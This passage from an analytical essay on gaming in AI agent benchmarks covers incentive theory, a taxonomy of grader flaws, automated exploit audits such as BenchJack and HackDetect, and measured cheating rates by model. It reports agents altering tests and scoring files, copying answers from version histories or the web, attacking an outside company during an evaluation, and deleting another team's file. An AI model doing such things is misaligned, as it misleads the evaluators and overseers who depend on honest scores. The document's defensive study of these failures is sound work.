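Economists have studied similar problems in pay and examinations. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that these teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. In their model, rewards affect how workers divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work, so a bonus for a measured task draws attention away from the others.

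Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to offer no bonus. Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the client should pay a fixed wage. This result depends on their assumption that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. Customer demand might similarly motivate AI developers and direct their work without a ranking. If so, an evaluator who cannot test an essential skill might do better to publish no ranking, because choosing at random among the measurable skills would not reward work on the untested one unless developers believed it might be tested.

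Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject equally if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of this kind of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. In their model, a worker performs two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. The employer wants both done, and tosses a coin to decide which will earn the higher reward.

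Returns in this model are linear, unlike in the square-root example, so the worker needs another reason to divide the effort. That reason is *risk aversion*, a preference for a steady income over a gamble with the same average. If only the task chosen by the coin earns a reward, of 1 per unit of performance, and one task takes 20% more effort than the other, the model's formulas imply that a worker with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.4 or less works only on the easier task. The easier task gets 71% of the work at a coefficient of 1 and 55% at a coefficient of 4.

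The employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published rule is better than the coin toss if the employer knows which task is easier for the worker, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer cares too little about balance. They consider only pay that rises in proportion to performance. If the employer could use any formula, some published rule would do better than the coin toss. For example, an evaluator with tests for both skills could announce that the score will be the lower of the two results. A developer would then divide its effort evenly even with linear returns, and its score would not depend on a coin toss.

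Uncertainty can also weaken the incentive to learn anything. Suppose a student can study ten topics, the exam covers one, and a correct answer is worth 1 unit of effort. If each topic takes 0.05 units to learn, a student who doesn't know which topic will be examined learns all ten, because each has an expected value of 0.10. If each takes 0.50 units, the student learns none, but would have learned the examined topic if the teacher had announced it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult. The two-skill example doesn't show this problem because it fixes the developer's total effort. A small company, or any company facing a very difficult skill, may respond better to a definite target.

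Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, assume instead that effort never improves the candidate. In one of their examples, candidates have marks from 1 to 100, and those with a true mark of at least 50 are qualified. Raising a mark by one point takes effort worth a third of an acceptance. A pass mark of 52 selects exactly the right people, but candidates at 50 and 51 have to waste effort to reach it. The examiner could instead accept a candidate with a mark of 49 one time in three, a candidate with 50 two times in three, and everyone above that. An extra point would then raise the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which isn't worth more than the effort, so nobody would inflate a mark. With one candidate at each mark, the examiner would make two thirds of a wrong decision on average, while the fixed pass mark wastes effort worth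 one acceptance.

The random rule is hard to sustain. Once nobody has inflated a mark, the examiner can select perfectly by accepting everyone with at least 50, and candidates who expect this will start inflating their marks again. Braverman and Garg suggest making the marks themselves noisier, since restricting what an examiner sees is easier than making the examiner ignore it. A benchmark's owner is similarly tempted to run extra tasks for a more precise ranking, but running them reveals more of the hidden collection. Randomising between tasks may be easier to sustain, because Ederer and colleagues find the same balance of effort when the employer chooses the odds at the same time as the worker chooses the effort.

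Both models support randomness, but Braverman and Garg want it to prevent effort, while Truong and colleagues want it to spread effort over more skills. AI developers do some work of the kind each model describes, and the theory gives no single answer for a mixture.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Random choice helps most when developers guess correctly what society values. They have good information, because they can see what their customers ask for, but they also have reason to give more weight to profitable uses than to uses in languages whose speakers have little money. An evaluator could correct developers' guesses by publishing the weights it considers right. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates such weights for benchmark items from workers' preferences about the tasks that AI affects. It also argues that an item deserves weight only if developers can make progress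 on it.

However, publishing a benchmark's design, as Truong and colleagues recommend in their companion paper, would reveal its gaps. If the design shows that the benchmark covers only code repair, developers have no reason to prepare for a website test. The evaluator then loses the benefit of developers overestimating the range of its tasks. Disclosure is still the better policy, since developers would eventually notice that website tests never appeared.

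The model also assumes that developers want a high average score, when many want first place. Suppose ten developers have divided their effort evenly and have a skill of 0.71 in both tasks. If an eleventh does the same, it has a one-in-eleven chance of winning the tie-break. If it puts all its effort into code repair, it wins outright whenever the coin selects code repair, which is half the time. A prize for first place can therefore encourage the specialisation that random choice was meant to prevent. Testing both skills and averaging the results would put the specialist last, with 0.50, so using more tasks has an advantage besides reducing noise.

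The assumption most likely to fail for agent benchmarks is that higher scores always reflect real improvement. A developer can, for example, raise its score by training on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to put its model first, given a fixed set of datasets and competitors. Choosing the test datasets at random makes this harder. If the evaluator draws 10 datasets from 100, a developer who has trained on 20 of the 100 can expect only two of those to appear. But if all 100 are public, the developer can train on all of them.

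Random choice gives no protection against a shortcut that works on every task. In the two-skill example, suppose a trick takes 0.2 units of effort and adds 0.3 to the score. If it works only on code repair, the developer gains 0.19 from using it on an announced code-repair test, but only 0.08 under the coin toss. If it works on both skills, the gain rises from 0.19 on the announced test to 0.23 under the coin toss, and the agent's average skill falls from 0.71 to 0.63. The general trick is more valuable when the task is uncertain because it raises the score whichever task comes up. Reading the answers in a project's version history and altering the files that the grader uses are tricks of this kind.

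## Protecting the scoring from the agent being scored

An agent works by running commands on a computer, and the grader often starts on the same computer as soon as the agent finishes, so any file the agent changed or added is still there. A model taking an ordinary question-and-answer test cannot read the answer key or alter the program that marks its answers. NIST points out that an agent that can run code has many more ways to complete a task without doing it as the evaluator intended.

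Evaluators have caught agents using such methods. According to NIST, the testing organisation METR saw models modify tests and scoring code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web, and the models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Those answers accounted for about 20 percentage points of its score, though it might have solved some of the tasks without copying.

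The problem is worst in tests of hacking, because they measure the same skill an agent needs to break the test. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an average Linux system, breaking out of the test may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how they were scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

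### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share a computer, or even a running program | Grade a copy of the finished work somewhere the agent cannot reach |
| Answers within reach | The reference solution is on the agent's computer or online | Remove it, and restrict internet access to what the task needs |
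| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program | Read the text only as data, and reject anything in the wrong format |
| Instructions to an AI judge | The agent's answer goes straight into the judge's prompt, where it can pass for instructions | Mark off the answer, remove instruction-like text and check the verdict against fixed rules |
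| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the right word or number | Require a near-exact match, and try the grader on wrong answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than success, or does not count an error as a failure | Submit an empty answer to every task and investigate any that earn credit |
| Unverified results | The harness accepts a result that the agent could have written or altered | Protect the scoring files and check them before use |
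| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not require, such as administrator rights | Grant only the powers the task requires |

SWE-bench has two of these flaws. Its harness runs the tests in the same environment as the agent's code and accepts the results without checking them. It first restores the official test files but leaves other files the agent has added, so one short file can change every reported result to a pass. Wang and colleagues use this case to illustrate poor isolation but list it under unverified results in their audit, so the counts for each class of flaw are only approximate.

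Some flaws can raise an agent's score even when the agent isn't trying to exploit them. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, returns no score when its grader crashes, and later steps don't treat the missing score as a failure. A badly formed submission that crashes the grader can therefore avoid being marked as failed. Isolation can't fix other flaws. NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, published all 5,000 answers for one of its parts along with its code, and only new questions would fix that.

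The remedies make up the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Zhu and colleagues had published a broader Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. It covers whether success on a task requires the target capability and whether the score reflects success, so it also applies to mistakes in the tests, like those in SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that Zhu's team inspected benchmarks manually and found that such faults could overstate performance by up to 100%.

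### An audit of ten benchmarks

Going through a checklist by hand takes time, and designers have to repeat it after each revision. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for the flaws automatically. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where an agent's output reaches the grader. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it builds an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit has to start the benchmark the official way and can use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

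Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and WebArena. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit scored close to 100% without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of quite different environments, where the exploit worked on all the database tasks but not on everything else.

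The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task. One flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main weakness was poor isolation, unverified results or both. An agent can exploit either weakness without understanding the individual tasks.

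The audit doesn't show that any published score came from cheating. BenchJack could study the complete source code and its only job was to break the benchmark, while most agents are trying to solve the tasks. But the source code is public, so it may be in a model's training data, and an agent under enough pressure to score well could look for the same weaknesses. Even a score of 100% on one of these benchmarks doesn't show that an agent can do the tasks unless somebody checks how it got the score.

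### What "patched" means

A second coding agent then tried to repair the flaws, and after one round almost none of the original exploits worked. BenchJack then searched the repaired benchmarks for new exploits. The proportion of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Blocking one exploit achieves little when the agent and the grader still share an environment, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign.

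They repeated the cycle of audit and repair on the four benchmarks where the first round had worked: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, the proportion of vulnerable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These four were the favourable cases, so the other six benchmarks would probably have improved less.

Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. If BenchJack had an even chance of finding a particular loophole in each audit, it would miss that loophole in all three audits one time in eight. If it never detects a certain kind of loophole, more audits would not help. The repairing agent may also miss the same kinds of loophole as the auditor, because both ran on Anthropic's Claude Code.

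Adding a second, separate auditor makes it possible to estimate roughly how many flaws remain undiscovered, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one auditor finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second auditor found half of the flaws the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Together they have found 50, leaving about 10. If the second auditor is much like the first, 28 of the 30 flaws it finds might be the same. The same calculation then gives a total of about 43, of which they have found 42, so only about one flaw seems to remain even if there are really 60 in total. The estimate is useful only if the auditors search in different ways, for example if one is a team of security specialists.

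Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a more modest standard based on cost. An evaluator might call an environment effectively secure if an agent instructed to break it has failed after spending $10,000. If honest solutions cost less than that, high scores probably reflect ability. Under this standard, "patched" means the benchmark withstood a particular attacker with a particular budget, so the evaluator has to repeat the test when better models appear.

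A repair can also make the grader reject honest work, so evaluators should rerun known correct solutions after each round of repairs. There is some evidence that protections can avoid this problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby information or tamper with the scoring. Simple protections reduced the rate of exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

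### Tracing a misleading score after the run

Repairs made before a benchmark's release will miss some loopholes, so evaluators also need to check what agents did. HackDetect, the audit method developed by Shao and colleagues, looks for cases where the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the resulting credit made the agent look more capable than it was. The sorting-network task described earlier is one such case.

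Checking for all three links helps separate cases that seem alike. If an agent opens a hidden file but does not use it, the score is still sound. If it copies hidden labels but gets no credit for them, the score is not inflated. An empty submission that gets full marks has a misleading score even though the agent exploited nothing, so the second link can be missing when the grader is at fault.

For each run, HackDetect collects the task description, the log of the agent's actions (the *trace*), the submitted work and the grader's record. A broad search picks out events that might matter. A language model then judges each event without seeing the whole trace, though it can open particular files for more context. A final check rejects any verdict that cites an event or file missing from the record.

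The effect on the score is the gap

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. An evaluator can measure the second by closing the shortcut and running the agent again. Without a fair comparison of this kind, HackDetect can establish that a score is misleading but not by how much.

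Shao and colleagues could calculate the gap in five cases, on a scale where 1 is full credit. It was 1.00 for the empty submission. In EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, it was 0.86 for a loophole in the grader and 0.84 for feedback that revealed too much. It was 0.62 for the generator that always listed causes before effects. The smallest gap, 0.45, came from Frontier Science, where agents copied from the research papers on which the questions were based. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the others 0.40. Whether a run found the paper depended on the agent's own behaviour, so part of this gap may reflect other differences between the runs.

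Shortcuts inflate a benchmark's average score by the share of tasks where the agent used one, multiplied by the average gap between the score it received on those tasks and the score it deserved. If the agent used shortcuts on 5% of tasks and the average gap was 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, the benchmark score is 4 percentage points too high, enough to change the order of the leading models.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks and found shortcuts or scoring faults in 431 of them, about 18%. But 331 of those came from Frontier Science, where 67.0% of the audited traces had a problem. The rate was 5.3% without Frontier Science. AutoLab, a set of research and optimisation tasks, had a rate of 66.7%, though from only 36 traces. Five groups of traces, 820 in total, had no problems.

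None of these figures is an average for agent benchmarks in general. For Frontier Science, the audit covered only the 494 passing runs out of 960. For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Shao and colleagues selected traces that already looked suspicious. The figures also depend on treating copying a published solution as a fault, which it isn't on every benchmark.

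In 53 Frontier Science traces that people had labelled, HackDetect missed 9 of the 38 agents that had copied from the source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 that had worked out the answer. It probably doesn't flag one honest trace in six on every benchmark, since it flagged none of the 820 traces just mentioned. But its accuracy on one benchmark is clearly a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and if it did have that error rate where cheating is rare, most of its findings there would be false.

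Other tests of automatic detection also give mixed results. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems and made it easy to edit the tests or write code that worked only for the test cases. An AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In Thaman's experiments, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have little evidence of the other 28%.

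The agent's code can also look legitimate when it exploits the scoring. Shao and colleagues built a speed test that used the same inputs for a practice run and the measured run. An agent stored its results during the practice run, so the test measured only how long it took to look them up. Storing results is good programming, so a reviewer who read only the submitted code would have no reason to object.

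### Whose intent counts

In the speed test, the agent may have broken no rule, but the score is wrong. It still counts as cheating under the NIST definition mentioned earlier, which depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. NIST says such cases matter because the result may not carry over to situations outside the test, and because models that keep closer to the spirit of the instructions get lower scores than those that do not. It treats a model's willingness to go against what a user wants as a separate question that matters for real use.

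This definition requires the evaluator to have a clear intention. If the instructions don't cover web searches, one evaluator may count looking up a published solution as research and another may count it as cheating, so their scores will not be comparable. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, recommends that evaluators state the rules in the prompt and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark.

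CAISI also uses language models to review its logs. It says it gives the reviewing model a list of the likely cheating methods for each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, plus a category for anything else. People confirmed each case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it.

Clear rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 traces. Without a rule against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, mostly by finding published solutions or reading answers from the evaluation system. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, found far less cheating, but they did not all measure the same thing. NIST's 0.3%, for example, was a share of all logs, including failures.

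Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation system. Four models cheated more after a warning. These increases may be due to chance, because each model had only 23 attempts with each prompt, so one extra case would add more than 4 percentage points.

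It is also unclear how to score a run in which the agent cheated. In Kouremetis's baseline, the average pass rate was 41.5% if cheated passes count as successes and 26.1% if they count as failures. The rate the models could have achieved honestly could be anywhere between the two. METR had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often on more than 100 coding tasks that METR couldn't tell how capable it was, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The reliable solution is to close the loophole and run the task again.

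### Planted values and planted loopholes

An evaluator can make some cheating easier to prove by hiding random values where an honest agent has no reason to look. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend these values, called *canaries*. If a canary turns up in an agent's work, the agent has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and the evaluator should not rely on its score. Researchers already plant canaries in test data to find out later whether a model trained on it.

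A long random value is practically impossible to guess, so a match is strong evidence that the agent had access to the file. It is weaker evidence of cheating, because an agent may print every file in a folder while looking for something else. Undetected cheating is probably more common than false alarms, since an agent can read an answer and use it without repeating the canary next to it. The evaluator could reduce this problem by planting a distinctive wrong answer where an agent might look for the real one, because giving that answer would show that the agent had copied it. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test how many cheating agents canaries would catch.

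*Hack-verifiable* tasks include a deliberate loophole. The evaluator knows exactly what using it involves, so a program can detect it without a person or an AI judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such loopholes to Terminal-Bench and measures how often leading models use them. The prompts differ in how much they reveal about the loophole, so the experiment can also test whether a general warning works against a loophole the prompt doesn't mention. This matters because evaluators can't warn agents about specific loopholes they haven't found.

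Planted loopholes measure how readily a model exploits a loophole, but not how often it finds one. Some models will exploit an obvious loophole but would never have discovered a subtle one, and a model may ignore the planted loophole and use one that the designer missed. Evaluators therefore can't subtract the measured rate from a score on the ordinary benchmark, but they can use it to decide which models' traces to examine most carefully.

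### How much models differ

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results from the same test, including the Claude models' results.

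| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top of the table mean little. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but not for the difference between 4% and 63%.

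The test also covers behaviour other than gaming a score. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file another team was using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it would not necessarily inflate a benchmark score.

How often a model cheats can also depend on the circumstances. In Thaman's experiments, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, finds that seeing other agents' behaviour has a large effect. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated before they had seen any other agent's work. The share was 94% among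 agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

The effect lasted beyond the original task. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An evaluator who lets agents share notes, or keeps one agent's notes for its next attempt, should therefore delete rejected cheats from the record rather than just label them. Otherwise, one agent's discovery can raise the scores of many runs that the evaluator treats as independent.

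When models differ widely in how often they use shortcuts, an unprotected benchmark is unfair as well as inaccurate. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of the tasks honestly, and a shortcut works on all the rest. The lowest and highest rates of shortcut use in the table are 0.8% and 62.8%. If the two models use the shortcut at those rates on the tasks they can't solve, they score 60.3% and 85.1%, though both would score 60% if the shortcut were closed.

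## When working to the criteria is real improvement

Closing shortcuts protects a benchmark's scores, but much of what agents and developers do to raise them is what the designers hope for. An agent can learn from the criteria what the work requires. In the login example, an agent that knows the grader will try empty and null passwords makes sure its repair handles both, as a careful programmer would.

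A capable worker also measures the result, corrects it and measures again. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 36 tasks that each start from a working but inefficient solution. The agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it and can run an evaluation script along the way, but a separate evaluation determines the final score. Persistence in testing and revising predicted that score better than the quality of the first attempt did. Persistence may partly reflect general ability, but an agent that never ran the script would not have known whether its changes helped.

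Shared criteria have also helped whole fields. Image recognition researchers spent almost a decade working to improve their ImageNet scores, and Recht and colleagues found that models that did better on the original test also did better on new images.

### Looking up a known answer

The sorting-network task, in which an agent received full credit for a published answer, comes from AutoLab. The network has to sort 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The agent starts with a network that uses 80, and the best published one uses 60. Shao and colleagues call the agent's score misleading because they think the task tests search. But AutoLab's description lists two ways to get a good network: a careful search and reproducing a layout from the literature.

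An engineer who needed such a network would look it up and check it, since spending hours on a new search would waste the employer's money. The check is easy, because a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every other list too, and there are only 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones.

The score is therefore good evidence that the agent can supply an efficient network on request, but not that it can discover one. A less thorough lookup would still earn most of the credit. Full marks for 60 comparisons imply that AutoLab's score for this task rises linearly from 0 at 80 comparisons to 1 at 60, so each comparison saved adds 0.05. Batcher's odd-even merge sort, a textbook method, uses 63 comparisons and would score 0.85.

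Shao and colleagues recommend testing discovery with a new or unpublished instance and withholding the best known result. A designer could, for example, penalise some comparisons more than others, so that the published layouts no longer solve the problem. It would be easier to keep the task and describe it as a test of finding and applying known results, which is also a useful ability.

### Paying for honest effort

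Computer scientists who study how people respond to automated decisions at first treated most adaptation as a nuisance. *Strategic Classification* (2015) defines gaming as using methods that break no rule but give an unintended advantage, and looks for decision rules that stay accurate despite it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that some of the effort people put into adapting makes them better at what the evaluator cares about. They ask when an evaluator who sees only results can get people to choose that kind of effort.

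In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees measurements, such as test results, but not the effort itself, and combines the measurements into a score. The agent picks the division of effort that scores highest.

Suppose a coding agent can spend an hour on honest work, which adds 2 points on the visible tests and 2 on the hidden ones. It can also spend the hour on special-casing, which means writing code that handles only the cases in the visible tests. That adds 3 points on the visible tests and nothing on the hidden ones. If the score gives the visible tests a weight of $v$ and the hidden tests a weight of $h$, honest work pays better when

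$$2v + 2h > 3v, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > \tfrac{1}{2}v$$

Hidden tests therefore need more than a third of the total weight for honest work to score higher than special-casing. If the weights add up to 1, an hour of honest work always scores 2 points. An hour of special-casing scores 3 points when there are no hidden tests, 2.4 when they have a fifth of the weight, and 1.5 when they have half.

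Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example uses the same numbers for a student. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the exam mark and the homework mark. An hour of cheating on the exam adds 3 points to the exam mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Studying is therefore a slower way to raise either mark, but if the teacher weights the two equally, it adds 2 points an hour to the overall grade, while cheating or copying adds only 1.5.

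Whether any weights can make the student study depends on how quickly the student could raise both marks by the same amount without studying. Matching one hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. That is longer than an hour, so some weights will work. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no scheme in which better marks earn a better grade would make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison determines in general whether such a scheme can produce the effort the evaluator wants, and that whenever one can, a weighted sum can too. Diminishing returns change which weights work but not whether any do.

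The result explains why hidden tests cannot make up for poor isolation. A file that turns every test result into a pass, like the one that works on SWE-bench, raises visible and hidden scores together. If an hour spent on such a trick adds 3 points to each score, 40 minutes of it can replace an hour of honest work, and no weighting of the two scores will favour the honest work. The evaluator has to block the trick or make it require much more effort.

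In the model, the agent knows how the evaluator will score it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that only partly understand the scoring rule. An agent that doesn't expect hidden tests will behave as if $h$ were zero, which is another reason to publish what such tests cover.

### Gaming and causation

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows which activities are the valuable ones. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, examine what this knowledge involves. They define the improvement that a rule produces as

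$$I = E[Y_{\text{after}}] - E[Y_{\text{before}}]$$

where $Y$ is the quality the evaluator cares about, before and after people respond to the rule. If $I$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, even if everyone's score has gone up.

Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants notice this and contribute more. This makes them better programmers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more. The company's records may look the same in both cases, because skill and contributions are correlated either way.

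Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Under mild assumptions, anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Observational data alone generally can't settle that, so the designer needs experiments or prior knowledge. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), later researchers who designed rules to encourage improvement had to make assumptions about the causes involved.

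Rewarding test results can lead to better code, even though test results are an effect of good code and not a cause of it. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on an effect can still produce improvement if changing the underlying cause along with the effect takes less effort than changing the effect alone. For example, repairing a login fault makes the login tests pass. If the repair takes ten minutes and faking the test results takes three hours, an agent that aims only to pass the tests will repair the fault.

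The definition has a weakness for this purpose, because it depends only on the average. If training raises an agent's score by 20 points and its ability by 1, the result qualifies as improvement, but an evaluator also needs to know how much of the gain is real. That is easier to find out for AI agents than for job applicants, because a developer can copy an agent, optimise only one copy, and compare the two on new tasks.

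### Teaching to the test

People in education have argued about the same problem for decades. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that achievement tests can be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that the scores lose this value and distort teaching once they become the goal. W. James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, argued in the 1980s that pressure to raise scores can improve teaching if the test measures skills worth having. He later distinguished between teaching the particular questions on a test and teaching the knowledge and skills that the questions sample. This is much like the distinction between adapting to a benchmark's items and adapting to its kind of task.

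Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, divides test preparation more finely. Supporters of high-stakes tests want teachers to work harder, teach more and work more effectively, and nobody defends cheating. The dispute is about the practices in between, which Koretz calls reallocation (moving time towards what the test covers), alignment (fitting the curriculum to the test) and coaching (preparing pupils for the test's particular format and recurring patterns).

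Reallocation is hard to judge because it can help pupils and inflate their scores at the same time. Suppose a syllabus has ten equally important topics, a test covers four of them, and pupils know half of every topic. The school then moves teaching time to the four tested topics, and pupils end up knowing 80% of those and 40% of the other six. Their test score rises by 30 points, but their knowledge of the whole syllabus rises by only 6, to 56%. Popham could point to the 6 points of real learning, and Campbell could point out that the score gain exaggerates that learning fivefold. If knowledge of the untested topics had fallen to 30%, the test score would have risen just as much, but pupils would have gained nothing overall.

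Koretz and colleagues measured such inflation in a US school district that had changed its test. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year after the change, then recovered over the next four years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had before the change, so the recovery came largely from adapting to the new test. Evaluators could check agents for the same inflation by running the newest ones on a sound benchmark that developers no longer train for.

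### Optimising against a benchmark before release

Shashwat Goel, an AI researcher, argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, whatever its name suggests. In the effort model, agents and developers will find the activity that earns the most points for the least effort, so the benchmark measures that activity, even if it is special-casing.

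Goel responds to the common advice that a new benchmark should have the lowest possible scores at launch. One way to get low scores is to drop every question that a leading model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the designer keeps the 300 it got wrong. That model scores 0% at launch. If it had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, an equally able new model would score about 70%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the jump would be smaller, but some of the apparent progress would still not be real.

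Goel advises designers to imagine a model that has trained on many similar tasks until it scores 90%, and to ask what it still could not do. Goel also suggests that they optimise against the benchmark themselves before releasing it, with the tools that others will use later. They can tune a harness, train a small model and read its output, ask a coding agent to look for shortcuts, or consult people who improve models for a living. For multiple-choice tests, Goel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer choices without the questions, to find out how many items it could solve. Goel also reports that at least half of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, can be answered without the images.

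Goel argues that a shortcut current models don't use is harmless only at launch, whereas some designers say it doesn't matter. If the benchmark succeeds, developers will work to raise their scores and will eventually find the shortcut. By then, people may have drawn conclusions about which models and training methods are better.

The argument is sound advice, but the slogan doesn't hold for every benchmark. The simplest way to raise a score depends on who is trying and how hard. ImageNet scores ranked models correctly for years because most researchers raised their scores by trying to build better models. Optimising against a benchmark before release, like BenchJack's audits, also reveals only the shortcuts that the designer's tools can find.

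PostTrainBench is Goel's example of a benchmark whose simplest strategy differs from its stated purpose. Its designers want to measure progress towards AI systems that improve themselves by automating AI research. An agent gets ten hours, web access and one H100 (a powerful AI chip). For each of several tests, it has to train a small language model of one to four billion parameters to score as well as possible.

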